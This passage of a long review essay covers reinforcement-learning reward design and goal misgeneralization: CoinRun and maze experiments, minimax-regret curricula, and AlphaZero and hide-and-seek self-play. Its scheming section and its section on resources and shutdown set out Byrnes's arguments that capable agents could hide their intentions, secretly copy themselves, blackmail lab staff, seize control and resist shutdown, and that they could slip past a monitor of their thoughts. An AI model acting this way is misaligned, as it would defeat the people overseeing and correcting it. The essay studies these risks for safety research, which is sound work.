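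Byrnes gives the example of people who refuse to try an addictive drug because of their learned values, even though it would strongly activate their brain's reward system. Some people with alcoholism bring their reward into line with their values by taking disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. Most people would call that sensible, but an AI that edited its own reward to protect a goal its designers never intended would be doing much the same thing.

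Developers already deal with such failures by trial and error. They train an agent, watch what it does, switch it off if it misbehaves, change the reward or environment, and try again. In the boat-racing game *Coast Runners*, an agent collected points by driving in circles, which a designer could fix by rewarding progress along the course. Byrnes expects this method to keep working for a while, but it relies on the agent not interfering. A sufficiently good planner would anticipate being switched off and prepare for it, perhaps by hiding its intentions and copying itself to other computers. Developers might notice early attempts at concealment, but Byrnes expects them to train away the visible signs and carry on.

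Rewarding the assistant only for the next hour's fitness would give it less reason to seize control, and Byrnes accepts that such short horizons reduce the danger. But they also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton present as a main advantage of learning from experience.

### Objections from his readers

One reader doubted that an agent would learn to extort praise, because while its values were forming it would be too weak to coerce anyone without receiving negative feedback. The reader thought it would more likely acquire a complicated goal that fitted the feedback in training but led to strange outcomes later. Byrnes replied that strong learners explore widely and revise their early lessons. A chess program learns that losing its queen is bad, but it also learns when to sacrifice it. People 100,000 years ago had no ice cream or video games, but their descendants invented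 both, and both activate innate human rewards very effectively.

He also thinks that misgeneralized goals matter less in an agent that never stops learning, because the reward that follows a mistaken action corrects the value that led to it. The exceptions are actions the agent can't undo, such as editing its reward, and experiences it deliberately avoids, as with the drug. The reader answered that some questions never produce a correcting reward. For example, a person's innate rewards don't determine whether to value conscious beings made of software. Byrnes agreed that no one can write a reward that will reliably measure an AI's behaviour all the way to superintelligence. He had focused on cruder failures, such as violent takeover, because he thinks Silver and Sutton's plan doesn't prevent even those.

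Another reader asked why people don't cheat their own reward systems more often. For example, a mathematician would probably refuse a drug that gave them only the feeling of having solved a famous problem. The reader concluded that caring about the real world must come from outside an agent's own RL, through evolution, culture or imitation. If so, removing human data removes one of the few known sources of that care.

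Byrnes disagrees, arguing that agents come to want the things that preceded reward in their experience rather than the reward signal itself. An agent rewarded whenever a red button is pressed will probably want the button pressed, and may seize control of it, but it need not want to break open the wall and connect the wires behind it. If it connected the wires once, it would want to keep doing so, but it judges the idea beforehand by the values it already has. No experiment could settle the disagreement, because the kind of agent the two sides were discussing did not exist.

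### Rewards that depend on thoughts

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes extended his criticism to almost every reward function in the research literature. He calls a reward behaviourist if it depends only on an agent's visible behaviour or the state of the world. Such a reward can penalize only the lies that someone detects, so the agent learns to avoid getting caught. It may then see an advantage in secretly copying itself onto the internet. The copy could help the original with almost any task by earning money, buying computing power or blackmailing the laboratory's staff.

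Developers could plant false opportunities to misbehave and penalize the agent for taking them, but Byrnes doubts this would change what the agent wants. A prisoner who is punished for several failed escapes will still leave if a riot opens the gates. He also doesn't expect agents to prefer honesty just because it is a simpler rule. If a game-playing program can learn that the ghosts in *Pac-Man* are dangerous except when they turn blue, a more capable agent can learn to obey rules except when nobody is watching. In 2025 he largely exempted language models from this argument because he thought their abilities came mostly from pretraining, but he expected more RL to dilute pretraining's good influence.

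People sometimes care about things that nobody will ever check. *Reward Function Design* (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary button that would destroy a distant planet of happy aliens and get Byrnes's spouse a small bubble tea. Nobody would ever find out, but Byrnes would refuse to press it because just thinking about the aliens' suffering is unpleasant. He hypothesizes that the brain learns to recognize other people's feelings when people are present and stops adjusting this ability when they are absent. This would explain why people don't unlearn compassion just because ignoring distant suffering has no consequences for them.

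An AI could have a similar reward if a second program monitored its internal activity and lowered the reward for deceptive thoughts. The usual objection is that training would then favour deceptive thoughts the program fails to recognize. Byrnes accepts this for language models, but his *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) describes a design that might avoid the problem. The agent would learn its beliefs by prediction and its desires from reward, and store them separately. The monitoring program would read the beliefs, but the resulting reward would change only the desires, so training would not directly favour unreadable beliefs.

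A week later, Byrnes added a correction. If the agent happens to think of a deceptive plan that the monitoring program misses, it will still learn to use that plan more often. He also warns that human compassion is less reliable in practice than in theory, so copying it would not guarantee good behavior. Some rewards for internal states may do harm. He thinks rewarding curiosity makes alignment harder, which is a concern for open-ended systems that rely on a built-in reward for novelty.

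### Why agents may seek resources and avoid shutdown

Money, computing power and continued operation are useful for almost any long-term project. An agent that plans well will therefore tend to pursue them even if its designers never rewarded it for doing so, a tendency known as instrumental convergence. An AI Spanish tutor whose only goal is its pupil's exam result in five years could use money to hire teachers, train a better AI tutor or bribe the examiner, and it would have to stay switched on to do any of these.

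Training on human examples may limit what an AI will do to reach its goals. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that an AI has only two practical ways to accomplish something very difficult: imitating people or searching for actions that achieve a goal. An AI that imitates people picks up some of the limits on what they will do to get their way, but search has no such limits unless the designer adds them. For example, a language model that reads about people waiting in line learns to continue the story as those people would. An RL agent that watches someone queue for ice cream learns only that queueing leads to ice cream, so it would have no reason to wait if it could cut in line without consequences.

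One reader asked why an AI could not start by imitating people and keep their values as it moved beyond them. Byrnes replied by imagining millions of language models in a sealed simulation for the equivalent of thousands of years. To make lasting progress, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. He thinks only a method based on results would work, and that it would gradually dilute the influence of human text. The reader pointed out that people also invent things by pursuing results, and their social instincts stop most of them from becoming ruthless. A model that had learned something similar from text might keep it. The pretraining experiments don't settle this, since RL weakened the effect of the trading charter but left Anthropic's improvements largely in place.

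Turner, Smith and colleagues formalized part of the argument about resources in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They studied agents in finite, fully observable worlds where each state has a reward. They defined the power of a state as the average reward an optimal agent could obtain starting from that state, across many possible reward functions.

Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown and stay off forever, or remain on and later settle permanently in one of three other states. If four different rewards are randomly assigned to these four final states, an agent that gives enough weight to the distant future will choose the state with the highest reward. That state is not shutdown in three quarters of the possible assignments, so remaining on is optimal in those cases.

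The theorem generalizes this example to cases where the options left open by one action include a copy of those left open by another, with the states relabeled. The action that leaves more options open is optimal at least as often as the other across all the ways of assigning a given set of rewards to the states.

The theorem counts possible reward functions, and designers don't choose rewards at random. If they give the highest reward to shutdown, an optimal agent in the example will shut down. The theorem also describes optimal behaviour, which training rarely produces. In a comment on *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes likewise notes that most RL algorithms will produce an agent that maximizes reward after unlimited training in a finite, fully explored world. Outside those conditions, the agent might not know or care about its reward at all. Turner and Tadepalli later extended the theorem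 to non-optimal agents, provided that changing their parameters can readily redirect them towards different outcomes. Whether a particular training process meets that condition is an empirical question.

An agent may care about how events unfold as well as how they end. Byrnes gives the example of wanting people to remain in control. An agent that cared only about the final state could take control away and return it later, which this preference would rule out. An agent with the preference might accept shutdown even if staying on would leave it more options.

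*Physics of RL* presents a toy mathematical model in which training on more diverse tasks makes reward-seeking reasoning more likely to dominate, even if such reasoning is rare at the start. If real agents behave like this, the varied tasks an open-ended system generates could encourage it to seek reward for its own sake.

A reader of *Reward Function Design* suggested weakening the incentive to seize resources by making agents averse to risk. For an agent with resources w, the proposal uses

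u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where α sets the degree of caution. If α is 1, one guaranteed unit of resources is worth about 0.63, while a 60% chance of a thousand units is worth only 0.60. The agent would rather take a small, certain payment than gamble on a takeover. The reader argues that this would work almost regardless of the agent's other goals, but acknowledges that some of the assumptions still need testing. Training would also have to produce an agent that really valued resources in this way.

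### What imitation passes on

Learning from people has its own drawbacks. Silver and Sutton warn that agents trained to imitate human thought inherit its errors. An agent trained on the expert answers of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by the actions of spirits. Human text also contains a lot of deception, ambition and conquest. The model that Tice and colleagues trained on unfiltered text chose misaligned actions almost as often as random guessing would, which is evidence against the idea that imitating people leads to good values by default.

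Designers may also understand a reward better than the values a model absorbs from text, because they can read a short reward function in full. Changing a reward can also have a more predictable effect than most changes to a training text. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes points out that a program rewarded with +1 for winning a board game and −1 for losing becomes good at winning, and reversing the signs makes it good at losing.

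Reward offers this clarity only for goals that someone can define in code. Developers can explain honesty to a language model in ordinary language, but to write a reward function for honesty, they need a way to calculate it. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) gives this as a reason to expect the specification failures of older RL systems to return.

A reward learned from users is also less clear. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) notes that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. A user may praise the fitness assistant for high step counts because they believe walking will make them healthier. If the network treats steps as valuable in themselves, the assistant may keep recommending walks after the user injures a knee.

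### Sutton's view of control

At a 2023 discussion reported in Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued that giving advanced AI agents autonomy may one day be desirable, and even necessary. In a September 2025 speech in Shanghai, he said that "fear of AI is exaggerated" and that people and organizations who benefit from the fear encourage it, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

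The same month, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that power will inevitably pass to AI or to people enhanced by it. He argued that no authority speaks for all of humanity, that researchers will eventually understand intelligence and build systems more intelligent than humans, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

Byrnes also expects AI to become capable of running the world without people, but he thinks its goals would still matter. Working adults care for retired parents and pets that produce nothing because they like having them around, and AI could treat people the same way. Silver has endorsed the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He and Sutton may therefore want different things from their scheme, even though they designed it to let users direct an agent.

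### Which steps depend on human data, and which on ability

The argument for losing control has several steps, and only one of them requires the absence of human data.

| Step in the argument | Does it require the absence of human data? | Does it require a capable agent? |
|---|---|---|
| The reward favours something unintended | No | No, but capable agents find more ways to exploit it |
| A correct reward produces the wrong goal | No | No, but capable agents meet more unfamiliar situations |
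| The agent has no human restraint to inherit | Yes, though heavy RL might also erode such restraint | No |
| It seeks resources and avoids shutdown | No, but human examples may weaken the tendency | Yes, it has to plan ahead and understand that people can stop it |
| It manipulates users or resists correction | No, but human examples may weaken the tendency | Yes, it also needs a way to influence people or its own computers |

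AlphaZero learned without human examples, but it models only a board and its pieces, so it has no users to deceive and no concept of being switched off. Current language models can draw on far more information about people and computers, but their training began with human text. Byrnes worries about an agent that both learns without human examples and can plan over long periods in the real world.

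Below that level of ability, developers can still correct a reward when they see it fail. Goal misgeneralization is harder to spot, but it doesn't require a powerful agent, so researchers can study it in small agents.

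## Reinforcement-learning experiments on which goal an agent learns

Small game-playing agents that start from random weights can get their goals only from the reward, the environment and the learning algorithm. Researchers can train hundreds of these agents, changing one detail at a time, to test how much control developers keep over an agent's goals when they have no training text to select.

### The coin at the end of the level

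The best-known case uses CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. A character starts on the left, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested it on levels where the coin could be anywhere. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, even though the reward was correct throughout training.

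A success rate alone can make this failure look like partial success. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent collected the coin in 59% of the levels with a randomly placed coin. A baseline agent collected it in 55.5%, and the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards could explain the difference.

The failure became much rarer when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, and randomizing it in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over only the last fifth of each level went on to find coins anywhere. The language model in the trading experiment was similarly sensitive to a 2% share of conflicting cases.

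The original training levels varied widely in layout, which taught the agent to handle new obstacles. But the coin was always at the right-hand end, so this variety didn't determine whether the agent learned to seek the coin or to reach that end. A curriculum can therefore produce endless new levels and still leave the agent's goal undetermined.

Langosco and colleagues found other proxy goals in mazes. An agent that trained with cheese always in the upper right corner kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. When the researchers let the cheese appear in a small region around the corner, the agent still relied partly on location. It stopped doing so only when the region was quite large. In another task, an agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce during training. When they were plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect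 them all before opening the last chest, and sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

The CoinRun agent also had two wrong goals. Like many RL agents, it consisted of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran through it in all 114 trials in which the agent reached it. The critic had diverged from the reward, as Byrnes warned a learned value function can, but the actor had also diverged from the critic, so a developer who inspected only the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

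### Predicting the goal from the training history

If several goals fit the training levels equally well, something other than reward determines which one the agent learns. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with 108 agents that learned to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Some agents trained on one target object, and others trained on a second target after the first. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

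The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly, although training had never asked them to choose. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

P(A over B) = σ(score of A − score of B),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Scores fitted to three quarters of the data correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 90% of the remaining pairs. The agents generally cared more about shape than colour. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. When the two targets shared a feature, agents valued that feature more and learned less about whatever was new in the second target.

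Brown and Young used these patterns to build a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. The model represents an agent as ten numbers and simulates how training on each target changes them. After being fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it could predict the preferences of agents with two. This suggests that developers may eventually be able to predict an agent's goal before testing for it.

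But these agents all used one network design and one kind of maze, and small changes may reverse the pattern. In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it usually followed colour rather than shape.

### Levels that separate two goals

To decide to scatter the coins, a developer must first guess that the agent might learn to run to the end. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a training method that doesn't depend on such a guess. Its main example is a mouse in a maze. The true goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner, where the cheese usually is.

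Each level θ is one arrangement of walls, mouse and cheese, and a policy π is a rule for choosing actions. The expected value V(π; θ) is the average total reward that the policy earns in that level, with later rewards counting slightly less. Regret is the gap between this value and the best value any policy could achieve there:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where the maximum is over all policies π′. If the best possible value is 1 and the mouse averages 0.3, its regret is 0.7. If walls block every route to the cheese, the best possible value is 0, so the regret is 0 too.

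A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, as when the cheese is in the corner. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best value for the true goal. Most levels with the cheese elsewhere are C-distinguishing for some value of C. The share of C-distinguishing levels is α in training and a larger β in deployment, when the agent is in use. All other levels are non-distinguishing.

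Ordinary RL tries to maximize the average value over the training levels. Real training never does this perfectly, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues suppose that it may stop at any policy within ε of the maximum. Their first theorem says that if values lie between 0 and 1 and α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and satisfies

V(π; training) ≥ max V(π′; training) − ε

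V(π; deployment) < max V(π′; deployment) − βC.

If levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one are rare enough, a policy can pursue the wrong goal on every level and still perform well enough to be an acceptable result of training.

Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels, reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1 in every level, and training allows an average reward up to 2% below the best possible. A mouse that always goes to the corner earns 1 in the other 99% of levels, so its average reward is at least 0.99. That is at most 1% below the best possible average of 1, so training need not correct its behavior. If the cheese is away from the corner in every deployment level, the same mouse could earn nothing.

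The theorem shows that training could accept such a policy, but whether training produces one depends on which goals the network learns most easily, as in Brown and Young's experiments.

### An adversary that looks for regret

In unsupervised environment design, a program called the adversary chooses the levels an agent trains on, which creates a self-generated curriculum. The adversary usually looks for levels where the agent's regret is high. PAIRED, the 2020 method that formalized this approach, estimated regret by having a second agent attempt the same level (*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, 2026). The estimate was the second agent's score minus the first's.

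Choosing the levels where an agent scores worst rewards the adversary for finding impossible levels. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in the cheese task, the mouse could not reach the cheese in about 80% of the levels the adversary kept, compared with about 18% of randomly generated levels with the cheese in the corner. The agents did not learn to perform well in any kind of level. Choosing levels by regret avoids this problem because regret is zero when no policy could succeed.

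Minimax regret training looks for the policy with the smallest regret on the mix of levels that is worst for it:

min over π of [max over Λ of G(π; Λ)],

where Λ is any mix of the possible levels and G(π; Λ) is the average regret over that mix. The second theorem says that every policy within ε of this minimum satisfies

V(π; deployment) ≥ max V(π′; deployment) − ε.

A policy that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has regret of at most ε on any mix of levels, including the mix it meets in deployment.

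In the example, the adversary would train the mouse only on levels where the cheese is away from the corner. The regret of always going to the corner would then rise from 0.01 to as much as 1, far above the permitted 0.02. A policy that passes this test must earn at least 0.98 on any mix of levels where a reward of 1 is possible. The method doesn't require identifying the corner as a proxy, because the adversary selects levels only by how much reward the mouse loses.

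Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of the best on every possible mix is within ε of the minimax regret solution. If the adversary finds the worst mix only approximately, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the adversary's error.

### Results in three maze tasks

Their experiments used three tasks in mazes of 13 by 13 squares. In one task the cheese was usually in the corner, and in another it was usually on a dish, the proxy. The third was a version of the keys and chests task. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also trained some agents without any distinguishing levels and others on only those levels.

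Domain randomization, the standard method, draws training levels from this fixed mix. The researchers compared it with two regret-based methods. Robust prioritized level replay draws levels from the same mix, stores those with the highest estimated regret, and trains the agent only on the stored ones. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random changes to stored levels. In the main experiments, these changes could move walls but not the cheese, so ACCEL could create new distinguishing levels only by altering existing ones.

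The methods also need an estimate of regret. The practical estimate subtracts the agent's current average score in a level from the best score any version of the agent has achieved there. The other estimate uses a path-finding algorithm to calculate the best possible score exactly, but such an algorithm would not be available for most realistic tasks.

| Task | Share of distinguishing levels that domain randomization needed | Regret-based methods |
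|---|---|---|
| Cheese usually in the corner | About 10% | All succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| Cheese usually on a dish | About 1% | Succeeded at some shares where domain randomization failed |
| Keys and chests | About 10% | ACCEL succeeded at every share above zero with exact regret, but did worse than domain randomization with estimated regret |

ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three tasks even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. Replay with estimated regret was the weakest of the regret-based methods overall. The agents that failed were still competent. They did well on ordinary levels and reliably reached the corner or the dish on distinguishing ones. Some of the better agents also failed when the cheese was in particular positions.

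The regret-based methods took about twice as long to run as domain randomization, but domain randomization did not match them even with extra training time. In the dish task, longer training gradually corrected the goal when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing. At lower shares, agents trained with domain randomization for 1.5 billion steps were still less robust than agents trained with most regret-based methods for 200 million steps.

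No single share of distinguishing levels is safe across tasks, since 2% had been enough in CoinRun. The threshold also depends on how noticeable the proxy is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the dish's position in six of the nine layers of the agent's input to produce a clearer failure, so the results are weak evidence of how often such failures would arise without that repetition.

### When the reward is wrong or the rare cases never appear

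These experiments are evidence that a self-generated curriculum can give developers more control over a goal than a fixed set of levels does. For instance, a regret-seeking adversary would soon move the parcel robot's bin away from the door, even if the designers had never thought of it. But control improves only if the reward is correct in the rare cases and the adversary can generate them.

If the reward is wrong in a rare case, the adversary will make the problem worse by choosing that case often. Suppose the parcel robot can trick its sensor, but only when the bin stands in bright light. A robot that actually delivers its parcels then has high regret in bright rooms, so the adversary will choose them until the robot learns to trick the sensor. With a fixed set of rooms, the robot might hardly ever have encountered the flaw. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable reward and acknowledge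 that real rewards may be wrong in such unusual situations.

The second condition fails if the training environment contains no distinguishing levels and the adversary cannot make any. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a general result that training in such an ambiguous environment may lead to goal misgeneralization.

In the maze experiments, when no training level was distinguishing, replay had no useful levels to store and the main version of ACCEL had none to copy. When the researchers let ACCEL move the cheese and change the numbers of keys and chests, it filled its store with distinguishing levels and prevented the failure, even though the original mix contained none.

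Somebody still had to write an editing program that could move the cheese. A developer using such a method no longer has to select the training examples but has to decide which worlds are possible, and the guarantee covers only those worlds. If the simulator always puts the bin beside the door, no adversary can move it. For situations that nobody can simulate in advance, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to methods that let an agent recognize unfamiliar circumstances and ask an expert what to do.

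### The difficulty of estimating regret

ACCEL's failure in the keys and chests task had a different cause. The reward was correct and distinguishing levels were available, but the practical estimate of regret was misleading. The estimate relied on the agent's best score so far, and the agent was unlikely to score well by chance in levels with only three chests, so there appeared to be little left to learn from those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think the bad estimates misled ACCEL more than replay because ACCEL is more flexible.

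This weakness is common. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) examined two widely used regret estimates in a robot navigation task, using 2,500 levels that ranged from ones the agent never solved to ones it always solved. One estimate rose slightly with the agent's success rate. The other varied so much that it often favoured levels the agent had already mastered. Agents trained with exact regret did well where the researchers could calculate it, so the problem seems to lie in the estimates rather than the theory.

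Both estimates use the critic's predictions, which could be a particular problem for controlling goals. The CoinRun critic predicted reward at the end of the level whether or not the coin was there. An estimate based on that critic could therefore miss the regret of running past the coin, the mistake the adversary is meant to find.

Rutherford and colleagues propose choosing levels by a simpler score,

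learnability = p(1 − p),

where p is the agent's success rate in the level. The score is highest when the agent succeeds half the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. Their method, which trains partly on levels with high scores, outperformed replay, ACCEL and domain randomization in four environments. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) also uses this score to choose levels.

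Learnability may be a worse guide to goals than to skills. If a mouse always goes to the corner and never reaches the cheese in a particular level, its success rate there is 0. The level's learnability score is then also 0, the same as an impossible level's, although the mouse's regret is as high as it can be. A curriculum based on learnability might skip the levels that would correct the mouse's goal, unless the mouse sometimes found the cheese by accident. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied these curricula as a remedy for goal misgeneralization. Rutherford and colleagues also trained their agents on some random levels, which might help if enough of those levels distinguished reaching the cheese from going to the corner.

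### Regret that no agent can reduce

Better estimates of regret would expose another problem. The second theorem assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about a level. On levels where it can't, even the best policy has some regret that training can't remove, and an adversary that looks for high regret may choose those levels forever. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) call this regret stagnation in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*.

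One example is a T-shaped maze where the agent can't see which arm contains the goal. The right arm earns 1 and the wrong arm −1, so guessing earns 0 on average. A policy with access to the goal's location would earn 1, so guessing has a regret of 1. In ordinary mazes, an agent can earn at most 0.9, so its regret is at most 0.9. The adversary therefore keeps choosing T-mazes, where the agent has nothing more to learn, and the agent may never learn to solve ordinary mazes.

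A game with 64 levers shows how much this can harm training. One lever is correct and earns 1, and the others earn −1. The agent is shown the correct lever in some levels but has to guess in others, where the rewards are ten times as large. A random guess in those levels earns about −9.7 on average, for a regret of about 19.7, while regret in the first kind can never exceed 2. Agents trained by replay with exact regret therefore trained almost entirely on the guessing levels. They succeeded there about 1 time in 64, which is the best possible rate, but they also failed in levels that showed them the correct lever.

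Beukman and colleagues developed a method called ReMiDi to avoid this. It first runs ordinary minimax regret training. It then removes the levels the adversary has already used, along with any that look the same to the agent, and starts a new adversary on the rest. Later training leaves the agent's behaviour in the earlier situations unchanged, so the original worst-case guarantee still holds. An agent trained this way chose the correct lever whenever it could see the answer. ReMiDi also did better in mazes where the adversary could blindfold the agent, and with four simulated walking robots.

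Stagnation matters for goals because it weakens the second theorem. When agents can't see everything, Abdel Sadek and colleagues can guarantee only that a policy comes within ε + g of the best value in deployment, where g is the unavoidable regret in the adversary's worst mix of levels minus the unavoidable regret in deployment. If the worst mix consists of T-mazes and the agent is deployed in ordinary mazes it can solve perfectly, g is 1. An agent that ignored the goal in every ordinary maze would lose at most 0.9, which is less than g, so the guarantee would not rule it out.

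Beukman and colleagues designed their tests to produce stagnation, and report that it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that rough estimates of regret tend to miss the unavoidable part. For example, an estimate based on an agent's past scores may not assume knowledge the agent could never have had. More accurate estimates would help the adversary find distinguishing levels, but would also lead it to choose levels with high unavoidable regret. Developers may therefore need something like ReMiDi as their estimates improve.

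### Tests with language models

Language models make these questions harder to study because they have already learned many behaviours when RL begins. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a simple case by fine-tuning a small model to answer as one of two characters, Alice or Bob, with about equal probability. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the opposite. The questions were the same under both labels.

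RL on questions labelled A rewarded only correct answers, but it made the model answer as Alice almost every time. The model's accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on questions labelled B. It still had the knowledge to answer the B questions, but training had selected Alice, a character that refused to answer them.

In another version, the labels were years, and the characters refused every question dated after a certain year. Training on questions from 2025 and then 2026 improved the answers for each of those years in turn but left accuracy for 2027 at zero. A developer who kept retraining such a model on the latest tasks would therefore always correct its behaviour a year too late.

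The researchers built these failures into the model, since none of the characters answered every question. The experiments show that RL can select among existing behaviours, but they give little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary models. Barzdukas and colleagues also analysed a simplified model in which RL changes only the weights of fixed policies. Policies that earn less than the maximum reward gradually disappear. If two policies both earn the maximum, the one that started with more weight increases its lead as long as worse policies remain. In the persona account, by contrast, examples that don't distinguish two characters leave their ratio unchanged. If real training resembles the simplified model, a proxy goal that starts with slightly more weight than the intended goal could become dominant without earning more reward.

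The environments that could reveal such a goal are also harder to build for language-model agents than for a mouse in a maze. ZeroGUI, a method described in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, uses a vision-language model to generate tasks from a computer's screen and estimate the agent's reward from screenshots of its work. This greatly widens the range of situations an agent can practise in and reduces the need for hand-written checks. But the reward in an unusual situation is only as reliable as the model's interpretation of the screenshots.

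## What self-play systems learn without human examples

In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself instead of an adversary that builds harder levels. The rules and reward that developers write determine much more of the agent's behaviour in some self-play systems than in others.

### AlphaZero's goal and its strategies

AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, started with random weights and learned only from the rules of each game and its own play. For each position, its network produces a probability p(a) for every legal move a and a value v, which estimates the final result. The program uses these numbers to search through possible continuations, and it tends to play the move it has searched most. When the game ends, the rules give a result z of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Apart from a small term that keeps the weights from growing, training reduces

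(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

where π(a) is the share of the search spent on move a. The squared term makes the value a better forecast of the result. The sum brings the network's immediate preferences closer to those it reaches after searching.

Everything in this expression comes from the rules or from AlphaZero's own games, and only z defines success. Competition also makes it hard for a wrong goal to persist. If one version of the program played to capture pieces, a copy that gave up pieces to force checkmate would beat it, and training would then change the loser's play. Opponents therefore expose some failures of a proxy goal, much as an adversary does by searching for levels where the proxy fails. After training, AlphaZero plays under the same rules, so it rarely encounters a conflict between winning and a close proxy that didn't arise in training.

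The rules constrained AlphaZero's strategies much less. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) examined what the network learned by using probes, simple models that try to predict a human chess concept, such as king safety, from the network's internal activity. Many concepts were easy to predict after training, although nothing had rewarded AlphaZero for playing or thinking like a person. Its knowledge of openings developed quickly at about the time many of these concepts became predictable. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it to choose moves.

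*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) looked for chess knowledge that AlphaZero has and people lack. It found features in AlphaZero's games that don't occur in human games. The researchers then extracted new concepts from the network and illustrated each with chess positions. Four of the world's top grandmasters studied these positions and got better at applying the concepts.

AlphaZero probably shares concepts with human players because the rules of chess make those concepts useful to anyone who wants to win. An agent trained without human data can rediscover what people know about a task and go beyond it. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) note in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that later self-play agents became superhuman at the video game Dota 2 and the board game Stratego, also without human data. All of these are competitive games whose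 rules determine the winner.

### Unrewarded subgoals in hide-and-seek

A clear reward can still lead to behaviour that its designers never considered. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes teams of agents trained at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each moment, the hiders earned +1 if all were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. The seekers could not move during the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Agents could grip objects and lock them in place, but earned nothing for doing so.

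At first the agents ran and chased. After about 25 million games, the hiders began moving boxes together and locking them in place to make shelters. After another 75 million games, the seekers had learned to use ramps to climb over the walls. About 10 million games after that, the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building their shelters.

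The researchers expected the contest to end at that point. But after about 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto it, and ride it to the shelter. This "box surfing" worked because the simulator let agents move themselves without touching the ground, so an agent on top of a box could grip it and carry it along. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built their shelter.

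Box surfing exploited the simulated physics, but the seekers were still trying to see the hiders, as the reward favoured, so it did not reveal a wrong goal. Baker and colleagues had penalized agents for straying too far from the play area, yet some hiders learned to leave the area while shielded by boxes. A designer can repair each flaw after finding it, but an agent does not learn from a reward for being hidden which ways of hiding its designers would accept.

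The agents also acquired subgoals. Boxes and ramps were useful to both teams, so the hiders learned to take control of objects they didn't need but the seekers might use. This is a small, observed case of instrumental convergence, and it arose without any human text about competition or power. Trial and error over millions of games was enough to produce it, without the kind of long-term planning that Byrnes worries about.

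It is less clear whether the agents came to pursue these subgoals for their own sake, as the agent that hoarded keys seemed to. Baker and colleagues retrained the hide-and-seek agents on five new tasks. The agents learned three of these better than untrained agents, but were slightly slower at learning to build a shelter around a fixed object. This is only weak evidence against a lasting drive to build shelters, because the researchers replaced the last layer of the network and measured how fast the agents learned, not what they preferred.

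The researchers also trained agents with intrinsic motivation, a built-in reward that here favoured situations the agents had rarely encountered. The agents moved boxes a great deal when the reward measured novelty only by the positions of boxes, but much less when it took in everything they could observe. A novelty reward therefore still depends on a person choosing which kinds of novelty to include.

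### Goals that an operator can change

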